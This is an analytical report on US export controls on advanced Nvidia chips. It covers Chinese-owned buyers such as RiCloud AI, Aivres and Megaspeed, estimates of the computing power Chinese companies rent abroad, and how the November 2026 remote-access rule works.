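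General Prohibition Ten also applies to domestic sales if the seller knows that someone is about to export the item illegally. Nvidia could sell to a Chinese-owned company in San Jose that planned to use the chips there, but not to one it knew would smuggle them to Shanghai.

### RiCloud AI and its parent in Shenzhen

CBS News investigated the two Chinese-owned buyers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 25, 2026). At CBS's request, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to trace smuggling and sanctions violations, examined corporate filings and other ownership records.

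RiCloud AI is a data center company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, according to *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the CBS report. Yuxing has also owned a similar business in the United States, a related company called RiCloud Corp., which it described as an "indirect wholly-owned subsidiary" when announcing a new American data center (Yuxing InfoTech, 2022).

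Yuxing is registered in Bermuda, according to Yuxing InfoTech's *Very Substantial Disposal Relating to Disposal of Land and Property* (2023). This doesn't exempt it from the headquarters test, which depends on where a parent company has its headquarters, not where it is registered.

CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from a college run by the Chinese military. The chairman, Li Qiang (not China's premier of the same name), used to chair Global Switch, a data center company that Australia's defense department dropped in 2024 over security concerns. A supplier would have reason to ask about these backgrounds, but they don't establish that the Chinese military has any role in RiCloud AI. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

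RiCloud AI was about ten weeks old when it became an Nvidia partner in late 2025. It later became a "preferred" partner, which gives it priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia didn't answer CBS's questions about its background checks.

One of RiCloud AI's customers is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer with a net income of $609,000 in 2025. According to CBS, RiCloud AI signed a $120 million agreement in 2026 to lease 300 servers with Nvidia B300 chips to Agencia. If each server holds eight chips, the lease costs $50,000 per chip. Datasection, the Japanese company reportedly supplying Tencent, paid about $52,000 per chip for its B300s, so Agencia would be paying roughly as much to lease the chips as it would to buy them.

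Li Qiang is also Agencia's chairman, which helps explain the choice of customer. After he took the post, Agencia committed to AI data center deals worth between $488 million and $598 million, at least 800 times its 2025 income. It told investors in February that it was reviewing opportunities outside whisky. It didn't respond to CBS.

It is unclear whether RiCloud AI has delivered the servers or where they are meant to go. The two companies began with a nonbinding letter of intent in January, according to w.media's *Taiwanese whisky company contemplates foray into data centers!* (2026). The agreement that CBS describes may be that letter or a later contract. In July, Agencia announced a $40 million to $50 million contract to build a data center in West Java, according to Benzinga's *Agencia Commercial Spirits Expands Into AI Computing Infrastructure In Indonesia* (2026). The leased servers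 might go there, but the two projects could be separate.

### Aivres and Inspur

Aivres, the server maker for INF Tech's racks in Jakarta and ByteDance's planned cluster at Aolani, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. BIS put Inspur companies in China on the Entity List in March 2023, and Aivres, the Californian subsidiary, then took its current name. BIS added six more Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, five in China and one in Taiwan, but not Aivres. Nvidia lists Aivres as an "elite" partner, its highest tier.

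The new name didn't change the company's legal position, because the Californian subsidiary wasn't on the Entity List before or after. But many sellers and banks screen customers by comparing their names with official lists, and changing "Inspur" to "Aivres" would avoid a match. Nvidia almost certainly knew about the connection, though, since it was already working with the company.

Adding Aivres to the Entity List would not by itself bar Nvidia from delivering chips to it in California, because the list's license requirements don't cover domestic sales either. But Nvidia might not want to sell to a listed company, because doing so would damage its reputation and increase its risk of aiding a violation.

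The New York Times analyzed trade records and found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. The buyers were Aolani and Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews.com.

The exports that the Times counted went to Southeast Asia. They are good evidence that Aivres supplied companies with Chinese customers, but not that the servers ended up in China. Some accounts go further than these trade figures support. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026), for example, describes the $5.6 billion of technology as going to China through Southeast Asia.

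Aivres's Chinese parent made little difference to whether it could export the chips, because the headquarters test depends on who receives them, not who sends them. Until November 19, 2026, Aivres could supply servers to a Malaysian-owned cloud company on the same terms as an American-owned server maker. It would have needed a license to send the same servers to an Inspur subsidiary in Malaysia.

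CBS also examined Topmost, a company reportedly linked to a California businessman whom prosecutors have charged with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. On its website, Topmost calls itself an authorized reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. In October, 2CRSi disclosed that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a client it had reported to the authorities (Deutscher, 2026, *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners*). None of this proves that Topmost broke the law. The alleged crime in the smuggling case is the export to China, which would be illegal whether the exporter's owners were Chinese or American.

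### When does sending the chips abroad need a license?

Suppose a Chinese-owned company has bought a server with eight B300s in California. The table shows whether the company would need a license for what it does next. The table follows BIS's view that the headquarters test applied throughout, and it leaves out the Entity List.

| What happens to the server | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
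|---|---|---|
| It stays in the company's data center in California | No license | No license |
| It goes to the company's own data center in Indonesia | License, because of the Chinese parent | License, because of the parent and the destination |
| It goes to an Indonesian-owned cloud company in Indonesia | No license | License, because of the destination |
| It goes to a Taiwanese-owned cloud company in Taiwan | No license | License only if the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies |
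| It goes to any company in China | License | License |

Agencia is hard to place in this table because it is unclear whether Yuxing controlled it. If Agencia is an independent Taiwanese company, RiCloud AI could have sent the servers to Agencia's data center in Indonesia without a license before November 19. If Yuxing controlled Agencia, the recipient would have had a Chinese parent and RiCloud AI would have needed a license. The companies' shared chairman is a good reason to investigate, but does not make Yuxing Agencia's parent.

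The license requirement also depends on the form of the lease. If RiCloud AI shipped the servers to Indonesia and ran them there itself, with Agencia only buying computing time, RiCloud AI would be the recipient and would have needed a license even if Agencia was completely independent.

### Who owned Megaspeed?

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). It reportedly separated from 7Road, a Chinese video game company, in 2023. BIS lists "7Road International" as an alias for Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Thailand, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes. This confirms the connection with the old name but doesn't show who owns Megaspeed now, because BIS lists aliases to help sellers recognize a company.

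The date of the separation matters because Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips in June 2024, seven months after the headquarters test took effect. If its ultimate parent was still headquartered in China, its suppliers needed licenses from the first shipment. If its new owners were really independent and based elsewhere, the headquarters test didn't apply.

Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. That is evidence of Megaspeed's independence but not proof, because one person can hold shares on behalf of another. Nvidia also had an interest in saying this, since it could have broken the rules itself by knowingly supplying a company with a Chinese parent.

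Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, is a Chinese businesswoman. Her nationality would not make Megaspeed a Chinese company under the headquarters test, just as an American chief executive would not make an Alibaba subsidiary American. Her role would matter more if she took instructions from a company in China, or if Megaspeed was actually managed from there.

There is much more evidence about Alibaba's financial influence. For example, Alibaba's unit Apex made advance payments, and Megaspeed offered shares in its own Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as security. Such a pledge protects a creditor if the borrower defaults, but it doesn't normally let the creditor run the borrower's business before then, so it wouldn't by itself make Alibaba the parent. The case that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed would be stronger if Alibaba could also appoint Megaspeed's directors or veto its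 purchases.

Megaspeed bought servers from the Californian subsidiary of one Chinese company, Inspur, and sold the computing power to another, Alibaba. Neither company had to own any part of Megaspeed to do this. If Megaspeed was independent and kept the chips in Southeast Asia, the arrangement could have been legal before November 2026.

### The investigations into Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 because it suspected the company might be diverting chips to China. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site in Singapore and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.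 The two departments first made this chronology public in a statement on November 17, 2026, covered in CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but this may not have ended the supply of its chips. Speedmatrix ordered $804 million of GB300 modules the following month, though it is unclear whether the supplier delivered them. A "no-sell" list works only if server makers such as Aivres follow it too. Nvidia's directory still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

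A committee from several government departments decided to put Megaspeed, Apex and the five related companies on the Entity List. Under the EAR, it needed only reasonable cause to believe that the companies posed a significant risk. If a seller applies for a license to supply them, BIS will presume denial. Bot Mutiny notes that the rule contains no statement that any diversion took place. The stated reason for the listing isn't about ownership either, so the listing doesn't show whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

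Singapore is conducting its own investigation. A day after BIS announced the listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees have focused on how the US government handled the case. They asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide records by December 1 on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether officials had halted the inquiry or transferred it to the Justice Department. EconoTimes reports that the Justice Department's public statement didn't accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

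Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It also says it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. A reliable census could provide useful evidence about diversion by showing whether any chips are missing. It would not show who controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips, or whether the sellers needed licenses.

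### Does separating from a Chinese parent make a difference?

RiCloud AI could legally buy chips in California without separating from Yuxing, even though its ownership could be traced through public filings. Separation would help only if RiCloud AI wanted to take chips abroad for its own use. Even then, selling the company to an owner outside China would no longer be enough to let it take them to Indonesia or the other four countries in the November 2026 rule, unless the new arrangement qualified for the exemption for US-headquartered buyers.

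Aivres's name change may have made its connection with Inspur less obvious to other companies, but its parent stayed the same, so the change had no effect on the headquarters test. Aivres would still be a Chinese company's subsidiary if it opened a data center in Malaysia.

A genuine separation from 7Road would have removed Megaspeed's need for licenses under the headquarters test, but it would not have stopped Alibaba from financing the company and using its chips. BIS could restrict Megaspeed's purchases by putting it on the Entity List, without having to prove that it had a Chinese parent.

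## How much computing power came by this route?

Leases found in news reports and company filings cover computing power equivalent to about 24,000 H100s that was running or delivered, or about 240,000 if every reported plan is included. Analysts who also allow for unreported data centers put the total at the equivalent of around a million H100s. There is hardly any evidence of how many chips Chinese companies' own subsidiaries bought.

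### The claim of "hundreds of thousands"

When BIS published its guidance in May 2026, Reuters reported that it was unclear how many advanced chips had gone to Chinese entities outside China in the previous year. The best-known estimate, hundreds of thousands, comes from one unnamed chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge" (Freifeld, 2026, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*). The article gives no breakdown by model, country or buyer. Chris McGuire made a similar claim but gave no number, so it isn't a second estimate.

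Someone in the supply chain could know how many servers left the factories for Malaysia or Singapore and whose names were on the invoices. That person would find it much harder to know who owned a buyer through several holding companies, or who logged in to the servers once they were running. Reuters was writing about sales to Chinese-owned companies, but the source may have been counting every chip shipped to the region for Chinese customers, including chips that belonged to independent cloud companies.

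"Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000. Blackwell chips cost about $45,000 to $69,000 each in the Megaspeed and ByteDance deals, including each chip's share of the server, so 200,000 would cost $9 billion to $14 billion. Aivres, the best-documented supplier, exported about $3 billion of Blackwell computers to Southeast Asia in almost two years, which would be 43,000 to 67,000 chips at those prices. For the claim to be true, there would have to be several suppliers of that size. That is possible, but it is a lot of hardware for subsidiaries to have bought without any of the purchases becoming public.

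The estimate was also misreported as it spread. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) applies the number to servers and credits it to the South China Morning Post. The South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* is a republished Reuters story and, like the original, applies the number to chips. A typical server has eight chips, so the mistake makes the claim eight times as large.

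### Converting chips into H100s

Some AI chips are several times faster than others, so analysts convert chip counts into H100 equivalents (H100e). The research group Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 2.53 H100e for each Blackwell chip in GB200 systems. The ratio is lower for B200s in ordinary eight-chip servers, which run a little slower. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), for example, equates 750 H100s with 330 B200s, or 2.27 H100e per B200.

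The totals below count every Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, so they may be up to a tenth too high for some clusters. They count an H200 as one H100 because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, though the H200 has more memory.

The H100e unit doesn't measure memory, which can matter more than arithmetic when a model is answering users. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, counts as 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 for that work.

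### What the reported leases add up to

| Developer, location and chip owner | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway (Nscale) | 2,304 B200s | 5,760 |
| Tencent, Osaka (Datasection) | 5,000 B200s | 12,500 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta (Indosat) | 2,304 Blackwells | 5,760 |
| Running or delivered | 9,608 | 24,020 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (Aolani) | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | 7,000 B200s | 17,500 |
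| Alibaba, Southeast Asia (Megaspeed) | 17,928 GB300s | 44,820 |
| Alibaba, Southeast Asia (Megaspeed) | 17,984 H200s | 17,984 |
| Alibaba, Indonesia (Megaspeed) | 5,000, model unclear | at least 5,000 |
| Tencent, Sydney (Datasection) | 10,000 B300s | 25,000 |
| Tencent, Indonesia (Nscale) | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| Planned, or delivery unconfirmed | 99,912 | 215,304 |
| Total | 109,520 | 239,324 |

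There is good evidence that the chips in the first group of clusters exist, although the names of the Chinese customers come mostly from newspapers' sources. The second group includes both firm orders and early plans. Tencent's lease in Indonesia was still only planned when EconoTimes reported it in December 2026. Aolani's own figures allow for at most about 26,000 of ByteDance's 36,000 chips by September.

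The table leaves out capacity for which nobody has published a number, including ByteDance's H100s and its Nscale cluster in Iceland, and whatever Moonshot used in Thailand. It also leaves out a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Moonshot canceled in the week BIS announced its November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

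Spending plans suggest that the table leaves out a lot of computing power. Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, one source told Reuters, and Alibaba's planned overseas spending was even higher, as AsiaOne reports. Tencent's two contracts with Datasection cost about $400 million a year, or about a tenth of that budget.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Datasection's Osaka contract costs about $81,000 per chip over three years. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 155,000 chips, or 387,000 H100e. Some of that business may have come from customers outside China, so this is only a rough guide to what Chinese companies had planned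 to rent.

The table lists only leases. Outside the United States, no purchase by a Chinese company's subsidiary has both a named buyer and a known number of chips. In California, RiCloud AI's 300 servers for the whisky importer Agencia would hold about 2,400 B300s, or 6,000 H100e, if RiCloud AI has bought and delivered them all.

The split between leases and purchases depends heavily on how Megaspeed is classified. If it turned out to have had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips, 40,912 of them (67,804 H100e) would count as purchases by a Chinese affiliate.

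### How one chip becomes three

A total can easily count the same chips more than once. For the Jakarta cluster, Chinese-owned Aivres bought the 2,304 chips, Indosat bought the finished racks, and INF Tech rents them. The chips would therefore appear in lists of purchases by Chinese affiliates, purchases by Asian cloud companies, and chips used by Chinese developers. Adding the three lists would count them as 6,912 chips. An analyst could also count Nscale's cluster in Norway three times, once each for Nscale, the subsidiary that signed the lease, and ByteDance.

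A contract can also appear twice under different descriptions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. This is almost certainly Datasection's Osaka and Sydney contracts combined, since they total $1.206 billion ($406 million plus $800 million) and 15,000 chips (5,000 plus 10,000). Adding Carnegie's figure to the table would count those chips twice.

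Alibaba's larger deposit in March 2025 was for equipment that probably contains 44,280 Blackwell chips, or 110,700 H100e. The table excludes it because Megaspeed's later orders may have been the first deliveries under the same agreement. If those orders were separate, the total rises to about 350,000 H100e. The table also excludes the 10,000 or so chips that Alibaba was probably already renting in late 2024, because they may be counted among the H200s.

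An analyst can avoid these problems by counting each chip once, in the data center where it sits, and recording its owner and user separately.

### Estimates that include unreported clusters

In spring 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could remotely use about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents (the median), with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value from each range and added them up. The estimate also covers data centers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. Zakaria applied a multiplier for undiscovered clusters, so the median depends partly on how much computing power Zakaria thought they held.

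The biggest uncertainty in the simulation was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. The table above omits it because ChinaTalk gives no chip count for it. The cluster could account for much of the gap between 240,000 and a million.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead calculated upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted chips sold to China, chips belonging to companies that don't rent them out, and chips set aside for leading US developers, which left about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent. For the lower limit, she added up reported Chinese rentals and got 670,000 H100e.

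King thinks the real number is probably close to her lower limit. That makes sense, because Chinese companies could reach 9 million only by renting every available chip in the world. Most of those chips belong to American companies, and Carnegie suspects that Chinese customers prefer data centers in other countries, where it is harder for Washington to gather intelligence on them (Carnegie Endowment).

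The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, published a similar figure in October 2026. It expected remote access to provide about 1 million of the 4.6 million H100e available to Chinese AI companies at the end of the year, according to *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026). If earlier trends had continued, remote access would have reached 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 and supplied over 40 percent of that year's growth in available computing power. This helps explain why BIS acted when it did.

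King and Zakaria both estimate roughly a million, but their agreement does less to confirm the figure than it would if their sources were independent. Both relied on press reports about Chinese customers, so an error in those reports would affect both estimates.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino tried to check the total at home and abroad independently. Corvino estimated that China's AI services and training would need about 558,000 H100e, then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any time. That gives 2.8 million, almost the same as Zakaria's total, but assuming 10 percent gives 5.6 million and 30 percent gives 1.9 million. The match therefore depends on a guess about the share of chips in use, and the estimate doesn't show how many of the chips are abroad.

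A million H100e equals about 400,000 Blackwell chips. The Reuters source's figure of "hundreds of thousands" is quite believable if the source meant all the chips that Chinese companies could use abroad, but there is almost no public evidence for it as a count of the chips that their subsidiaries bought in a single year.

Smuggled chips are a separate matter because they end up inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they totaled 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). Using Epoch AI's power figures, that would be about 1 million H100e if they were all H100s and 1.8 million if they were all Blackwells. Epoch AI's totals for Chinese ownership exclude both smuggled chips and chips rented abroad (*Introducing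 the AI Chip Owners explorer*), so they understate the computing power Chinese developers can use.

### How large is that?

| Computing power | H100e |
|---|---|
| Reported leases, running or delivered | 24,000 |
| Reported leases, including plans | 239,000 |
| All remote access, ChinaTalk's median | 1,026,000 |
| Foreign chips legally imported into China | 460,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
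| Project Rainier, Indiana, end of 2025 | 470,000 |
| OpenAI's total, end of 2025 | 1,740,000 |

ChinaTalk estimates that legal imports and Chinese-made chips together provide computing power equivalent to about 1.36 million H100s. The confirmed leases would add less than 2 percent to that, or about 18 percent with the reported plans included. ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote access would add 75 percent.

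The planned leases in the table are comparable to Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s that year, which is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per B300.

The legal supply could grow quickly, though. King reports that US licenses for the H200 allow up to 75,000 chips per customer. A single Chinese company that received its full allowance would gain three times the computing power of all the confirmed leases combined.

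The confirmed leases equal about 5 percent of the computing power of Project Rainier, a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. All the reported leases and plans together equal about half. Even a million H100 equivalents, shared among all of China's developers, would equal a little over two such campuses and be less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025.

These comparisons hold only if Chinese companies can make full use of chips abroad. Zakaria doubted that the companies could train large models on these chips because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This is a weak objection, because the heavy data traffic of training stays inside the cluster, and the engineers in China only need to send instructions and read the results. Latency would be a serious problem only if a company trained one model across several distant clusters.

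### Which models did Chinese companies train abroad?

The evidence is strongest for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the companies were training these models in Southeast Asia, and Carnegie concludes that both companies seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips there for their most advanced models.

It is unclear how much computing power went into those models, partly because reports differ on which chips the companies used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) says they used H20s, whereas TechSpot describes chips from the H100 and A100 families. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have almost seven times as much computing power, measured in H100e, as a cluster of 10,000 H20s.

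Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more disputed case. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in its development. The White House's accusation against Moonshot, quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), could refer to two separate sets of machines, one bought and one used remotely. Ferreira (2026) interprets it this way in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

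*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300s inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, the company also had access to banned chips in China, and nobody outside it can tell how much of any model's training took place there and how much took place abroad.

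Since the November rule, Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and Moonshot has warned that losing overseas chips could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. This is indirect evidence that both companies depended on chips abroad, although KIberblick also blames the delays on American developers' efforts to stop rivals from copying their models.

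### Which records would narrow the range?

Customs records can show how many servers enter a country and sometimes whether they leave. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. That gap is useful evidence of smuggling. But if a server stays in Malaysia, the records don't show whether a bank in Kuala Lumpur or a developer in Beijing is using it.

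Site surveys have a similar limit, because they could establish how many chips the buildings in Johor or Jakarta have power for, but it would be easy to hide who rents them. SemiAnalysis has done this kind of survey in China, mapping more than 1,000 data centers building by building after finding that published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15 (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). At Epoch AI's figure of about 2,090 watts per chip, 200,000 Blackwells would need over 400 megawatts, five times what Aolani had committed to in Malaysia for 2026, so the equipment itself would be hard to hide.

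The best evidence so far comes from company accounts. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how Nscale's filings led to that finding. Few companies disclose as much. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer.

License applications would help most, because they can list the number of chips, their location and the customer's ultimate parent in one document. BIS didn't have this information for rentals before the November rule. In August 2026, it was still trying to map how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cloud companies that want to keep large Chinese customers now have to apply, but those that drop the customers or rent out only small amounts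 don't. New applications also wouldn't uncover a subsidiary that bought chips in 2025 and hid its parent. To find one, BIS would have to match server makers' sales records against the buyers' ownership.

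## How did the law on leasing chips change in November 2026?

Until November 19, 2026, a foreign cloud company could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance or Tencent without a BIS license, as long as it had no Chinese parent and its country didn't trigger a license requirement. Since then, the cloud company's suppliers have needed a license if they know the data center will give Chinese customers more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. A cluster of 758 H100s exceeds that limit, and all the overseas clusters with a published chip count are bigger. A second new requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese customer will use them.

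### Why renting was different from buying

When ByteDance rents chips in Norway, the cloud company Nscale receives and keeps them, so the headquarters test doesn't cover the deal. Nscale doesn't send ByteDance any controlled items either. ByteDance's engineers send code and data to Norway and get the results back, and BIS didn't count using another company's chips this way as an export, reexport or in-country transfer.

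BIS had taken that view of cloud computing since 2009 and treated software similarly. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners use commercial software on its American server without this counting as an export, as long as they didn't download the program or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

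The 2022 chip controls made this principle much more important. A company training a model needs the results of the chips' calculations, which it can get without having the chips itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the hardware.

BIS could already restrict remote use when it granted a license for the chips themselves. Under the January 2026 policy on H200s for China, for example, the exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale (Morgan Lewis, *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China*, 2026). But BIS could only set such a condition if the sale needed a license, and a sale to a British company in Norway or a Japanese one in Osaka didn't.

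### The 2025 warning about training

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The same day, it published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, which warned that renting them could sometimes require a license. The statement relied on older end-use and end-user controls, which require a license for almost any item if the seller knows that it will help to develop weapons of mass destruction, or will serve military intelligence in China and certain other countries.

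BIS named three activities that might need a license if the people involved knew that the model would serve such a purpose:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud company that will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau
- starting to use chips that are already in a data center to train a model for such a company
- helping with the training as an American person or company

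Most rentals probably fell outside this warning. ByteDance's Doubao, for example, is a consumer chatbot, and a server maker supplying ByteDance's cloud provider would have had no particular reason to know of a weapons program behind it. The Chinese military might use any capable model, as BIS could point out, but that possibility does not mean the seller knows of a military use. BIS could still cite the statement later to show that it had not treated all remote training as free from controls.

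### From the August review to the rule

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS's enforcement arm was reviewing how Chinese AI companies got access to Nvidia chips overseas. The review began a few days after the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand. According to The Next Web, officials were compiling one list of countries with black markets that moved chips physically into China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The first list is ordinary work for export enforcement, but the second was odd because remote use was generally legal.

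The Commerce Department had already drafted and shelved rules on the subject, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of diversion. It was also unclear whether BIS had the authority to police cloud contracts, because its powers were designed for the movement of goods. The House had passed a bill in January to give BIS that authority, but the Senate had not. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) calls the gap in BIS's authority "perceived", which is fair because nobody had tested the limits of that authority.

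A new draft was under way by then. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it as a cut-down AI Diffusion Rule that industry might see in September. The department was still finishing the rule in November, according to two people cited in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, and BIS announced it on November 15.

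According to BIS, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and told BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still administers the rule, because the rule amends BIS's own regulations. But the rule's authorship and the shelved drafts together suggest that the pressure to act came from outside the Commerce Department.

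The rule is 132 pages long, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". An executive order requires the new terms, and BIS uses them for the same chips.

### How § 744.24 works

BIS made the license requirement for a shipment of chips depend on who will use them remotely. It did not declare remote access to be an export, so an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to a data center in Osaka still needs no license. The company that ships the chips to Osaka does need one, because of what the data center will do with them. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

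The requirement, in the new § 744.24(a)(1), applies to an export, reexport or in-country transfer if the person making it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center providing a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it if a seller, such as a server maker, deliberately avoids asking who the data center's customers are. BIS expects sellers and data centers to investigate those customers, including who owns them.

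According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers everything in 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, plus 4A090, the related .z goods, and associated software and technology. That would include the weaker .b chips as well as the .a chips. If the seller knows about the prohibited use, a manufacturer also can't avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign product, because § 744.24 removes the usual exception for products with only a small share of controlled American parts.

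Section 744.24 applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so it covers data centers in any foreign country, including Norway, Japan and Australia. Johnson describes the new restrictions as applying to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but shipments to those countries needed a license long before the change.

The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, because deliveries there aren't exports. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent a large cluster there without violating this rule.

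Access can be direct or indirect. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the rule covers computing power obtained through third parties. If Tencent signs a contract with a Japanese reseller that rents from the data center, Tencent's use still counts. This matters because Tencent reportedly dealt with Datasection, the owner of the Osaka chips, through an intermediary.

The control can also apply long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Korean cloud company buys 1,000 B200s for Korean customers, which requires no license, and two years later wants to rent them all to Alibaba. The chips would stay in the same place under the same owner, but BIS treats the new service as a change in end use, and therefore as an in-country transfer, so the company would need a license first. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the company bought the chips secondhand and had no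 part in the original export.

This is legally the most ambitious part of the rule. BIS still doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, but it now treats a decision to supply computing power to a different customer as a regulated transfer of the hardware. The two positions can be reconciled because the license covers the chips, not the service. Still, a cloud company challenging the rule in court might well start with this part.

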